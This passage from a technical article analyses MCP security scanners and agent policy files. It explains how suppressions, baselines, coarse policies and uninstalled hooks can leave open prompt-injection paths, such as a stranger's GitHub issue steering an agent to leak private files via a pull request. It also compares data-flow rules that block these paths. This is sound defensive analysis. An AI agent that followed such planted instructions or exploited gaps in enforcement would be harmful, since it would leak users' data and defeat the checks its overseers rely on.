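The baseline works well for the shell, because the shell is a new tool and creates new paths. It can't help with the other two changes, because they don't change the scanner's list of tools. The last row assumes that the client can read what `post_message` posts and write in the channels that `read_channel` reads. Outsiders can then use the chat both to plant instructions and to receive data, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 open paths. Four were already in the baseline, and the scanner has never flagged the other four because it has no record that `read_channel` returns outsiders' text.

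Baselines also depend on what the scanner counts as one finding. If it prints a single TF001 for the whole configuration and calculates the fingerprint from that code alone, connecting a shell produces no new finding either.

Scanners often make the broadest suppression the easiest to apply. In agent-shield, silencing one finding requires its fingerprint and a reason, but ignoring a whole rule requires only the rule's name. mcp-triage lets users ignore a rule on one line, in certain folders or across the whole project, and its makers advise starting with the narrowest option. Users can also lower a rule's severity. A finding lowered to low severity no longer fails a scan set to fail on high severity, but readers can still see it in the report.

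Expiry dates can bring an old exception back to someone's attention. When a suppression in agent-shield passes its date, the scanner prints a message and the finding returns. But the date is optional, and the function that checks it treats an unreadable date as one that hasn't passed. Unless another part of the program rejects the entry, a typo could make a temporary exception permanent. A distant date has almost the same effect. Snyk's example of its `snyk ignore` command, which is for scans other than Agent Scan, has the reason "patched file" and an expiry date in January 2031.

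### When a new server completes a path

An exception for a single tool is risky because a toxic flow depends on a combination of tools. Snyk notes that such a combination can expose an environment even if someone added each tool for a legitimate reason.

Suppose the developer in the running example connects the four servers in this order and scans after each one:

| Server added | Untrusted content × private data × public sinks | Flagged paths |
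|---|---|---|
| Files on the machine | 0 × 1 × 0 | 0 |
| Team chat | 0 × 2 × 1 | 0 |
| GitHub | 1 × 3 × 2 | 6 |
| Web fetcher | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |

After the second scan, the developer approves `read_file`, `read_channel` and `post_message`. Each approval is reasonable at that point because the agent has no tool that reads strangers' text and the chat is internal.

The effect of an approval depends on how the scanner treats a path with several tools when one of them is approved. The description of X002 covers only the single tool that turns green. One option is to hide any path that contains an approved tool. The scanner would then show 1 of the 6 paths after the developer connects GitHub, and 4 of the 18 after the web fetcher. All four warnings would be false, because those paths read private data through `get_file_contents`, which the limited token blocks. The approvals would hide the two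 paths that are actually open, because those use `read_file` or `read_channel`.

The other option is to hide a path only if the developer has approved all of its tools. The scanner then reports all six paths when the developer adds GitHub's server. The developer looks at `get_issue`, `get_file_contents` and `create_pull_request`, sees that they come from GitHub's official server and do what they should, and approves them. This hides all six warnings, including the two for the open paths, although nobody has decided that a stranger's issue may direct the agent to the developer's own files and then to a public pull request. When the developer adds the web fetcher, the scanner prints 12 new warnings, all for paths that the list of trusted domains blocks.

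An exception that names a whole path avoids both results. It should also record the setting that justifies it, such as "the Slack workspace admits no outsiders", because the exception is wrong as soon as that setting changes. A scanner that can't read the setting can't detect the change, so the exception also needs an expiry date.

### Company-wide policies in Evo

Snyk's default policies in Evo raise an issue for a security team only when one of a server's risk scores reaches 600 out of 1,000. Lower scores stay in the server's risk profile. The threshold therefore acts as a suppression before anyone has looked at a warning.

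According to Snyk's *Policies & issues*, all of a policy's conditions must match the attributes of one asset. A company could write a policy for servers that score high on both untrusted content and private data. In the example, that policy might match GitHub's server, which supplies both kinds of tool. But 17 of the 18 paths use tools from two or three servers, and conditions on a single server can't describe those paths.

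The exceptions are also coarse. Customers can't edit a default policy, but they can disable it for their whole tenant (their entire account). Evo then stops raising new issues under that policy and hides existing ones until someone enables it again. If a security team disables a policy because it misfires on one well-protected laptop, the team also stops seeing the issue on a colleague's laptop where the same server has a much broader token. Snyk lets only users with full access to the tenant disable a policy.

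A policy can also stop working without anyone disabling it. When Snyk replaced its older Risk index for AI models with a new score, policies based on the old index stopped raising issues, and customers had to recreate them. Those policies covered models, not MCP servers, but a drop in issues after such a change would look like an improvement.

### How exceptions go out of date

An exception can also become obsolete because the scanner improves. The mcp-triage project surveyed public MCP servers and published the mistakes it found in its own tool. The first pass produced 931 high-severity findings, most of them false. One harmless JavaScript function for matching text accounted for 77% of the code-execution hits. A later version reported 32 prompt injections, essentially all of them false, and the next release fixed the rule.

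A project that had saved a baseline from those early versions would have many fingerprints for warnings the scanner no longer raises. These entries do no harm at first, but they make the baseline longer and harder to review, and a later version could raise a better-founded finding with the same fingerprint, which the baseline would suppress. The survey also found that the scanner had been skipping tools defined in one common way in Python code, so a baseline from that period would have no entries for them.

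The survey covers the scanner's errors, not users' exceptions. For agent configurations, there seem to be no figures on how many suppressions have a reason, how many outlast the setting that justified them, or how many cover a path an attacker could use. Whitelists and ignored codes are usually stored on developers' own machines, so researchers can't collect them as easily as suppression comments in public source code.

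### Policy files that limit the agent

Another kind of policy file controls the agent itself. A program between the agent and its tools reads the file and decides whether to allow each call. Microsoft publishes an example for MCP in which rules for individual tools forbid shells, access to secrets and destructive database commands. The last rule denies every other tool with the reason "Tool not approved for this agent".

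Such a list of approved tools does little against the paths a developer already has. If it allows the seven tools in the running example, it blocks none of the 18 paths, because they use only those tools. But if the developer later connects a shell, the last rule denies it, and the 30 extra paths stay closed until someone adds the shell to the list.

Lists based on tool names have the same weakness as scanners that read those names. JFrog's *Configure Tool Policies* explains that MCP tools lack fixed identifiers, so JFrog's product matches them with text patterns, for example to allow `read_database` and block `delete_table`. If the server's author adds a tool called `drop_table`, the rule against `delete_table` won't stop it. An allow list would stop it, but one that permits everything beginning with `read_` would also admit `read_file` and `read_channel`.

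An approval rule makes the agent ask the user before certain calls. It blocks a toxic flow only if the user refuses the bad request, and in Anthropic's test about 86% of testers approved a planted dangerous command.

### A rule for the 18 paths

A data-flow rule takes into account what the agent has already done. It can allow a pull request in general but block one after the agent has read text that a stranger could have written. Here is a short rule in plain words:

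```
if get_issue has returned text in this session
then block create_pull_request
```

This blocks three of the 18 paths, including both open paths. The three run from `get_issue` to `create_pull_request`, each through a different private-data tool. The table compares this rule with a broader one and with the list of approved tools.

| Rule | Flagged paths blocked | Open paths blocked | Ordinary work it prevents |
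|---|---|---|---|
| Allow only the seven tools | 0 of 18 | 0 of 2 | None |
| Block `create_pull_request` after `get_issue` | 3 of 18 | 2 of 2 | Reading an issue and proposing a fix in the same session |
| Block all three public sinks after `get_issue` or `fetch_url` | 18 of 18 | 2 of 2 | The same, plus posting in the chat after reading a web page, and fetching a second page |

Even the narrow rule would block a lot of useful work, because many developers want an agent to read an issue and propose a fix. A looser rule would block the pull request only if the session had also read private data, and it would still block the same three paths. But an agent that fixes code almost always reads files on the machine, so the looser rule would stop nearly as much work unless it distinguished the project's folder from the rest of the disk.

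The gentler version has to check whether the agent has read both a private file and the malicious issue at any point in the session, in either order. If the agent reads the private file for the user at nine o'clock and the issue at ten, a rule that looks for the private read only after the issue would let the leak through.

Data-flow rules also have gaps. If the agent saves the text of an issue to a file and opens it the next day, the new session has no record that a stranger wrote the text. A rule that names tools also misses any tool that isn't on its list. If the developer adds a shell and doesn't update the broad rule, the rule blocks 2 × 4 × 3 = 24 of the 48 paths. The other 24 all use the shell to bring in text or to send it out. Adding a final rule that denies unlisted tools would block those too.

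MCP-scan once had a `proxy` command that could enforce rules of this kind. It passed MCP traffic through a program on the user's machine that could log or block calls. The sample rule on the package page blocks any tool result containing the word "error", so it checks a single message rather than a sequence. According to PyPI, rules are grouped by agent program and server. The narrow pull-request rule would probably fit, since both of its tools belong to GitHub's server, but the broad one needs to follow text from the web fetcher to the chat. The documentation for 0.4.5 mentions neither the `proxy` command nor the whitelist.

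Snyk now sells a comparable control. *Agent Behavior Governance* describes a product that checks each action against policy before it runs, taking into account the whole session, including the sequence of actions. The product became generally available in July 2026 and supports Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Snyk's article on a related product, Agent Guard, describes blocking a command that tried to send users' data out, and reconstructing toxic flows from the agent's record of prompts and tool outputs. Neither source gives a rate of blocked attacks or of wrongly blocked work.

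The control can also be installed without running. In one installation mode, Codex asks the developer to allow the hooks, the small programs that carry out the checks, and they never run if the developer doesn't accept. Each machine is also limited to 5,000 checks a day, about ten a minute over an eight-hour day. It is unclear whether an agent that reaches the limit stops or carries on unchecked, which would leave any open path unprotected.

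### Do scanners take policies into account?

No toxic-flow scanner appears to lower its warnings based on a policy file that limits the agent. A few do something close. For example, mcp-triage can check the settings that start each server on a machine, and one of its rules flags a server with access to the whole disk or home folder. If the developer restricts the server to a project folder, that warning should go away. Description-based scanners don't respond to fixes in this way, but the mcp-triage rule covers one server, not a combination.

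SignalSentinel accepts a list of capabilities that a skill's author declares, such as reading files or using the network. For one of its rules, it gives this list precedence over what it infers from the skill's text, which can remove errors caused by loose wording. But SignalSentinel doesn't enforce the list, so a malicious author could leave out the network and get a better result. A policy that blocks the network works whatever the author declares.

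Because scanners ignore these policies, precision can fall when a machine becomes safer. If the developer adds the narrow pull-request rule to the three settings, no path is open, but precision falls from 11% to 0%. If the developer instead suppresses TF001, the scan reports no toxic flows, but both paths stay open. Comparing the two machines by their number of warnings would therefore favor the second, which is less safe.

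A scanner that did read policy files would need to confirm that something enforces them because, as in the Codex case, the policy and the hooks can both be present while nothing checks the agent's actions. A safer test is to have the agent read a harmless issue and then try to open a pull request in a test repository. If the policy program refuses the call, the scanner can move the three paths to the bottom of the list and note which rule blocks them. If the pull request appears, nothing is enforcing the policy.
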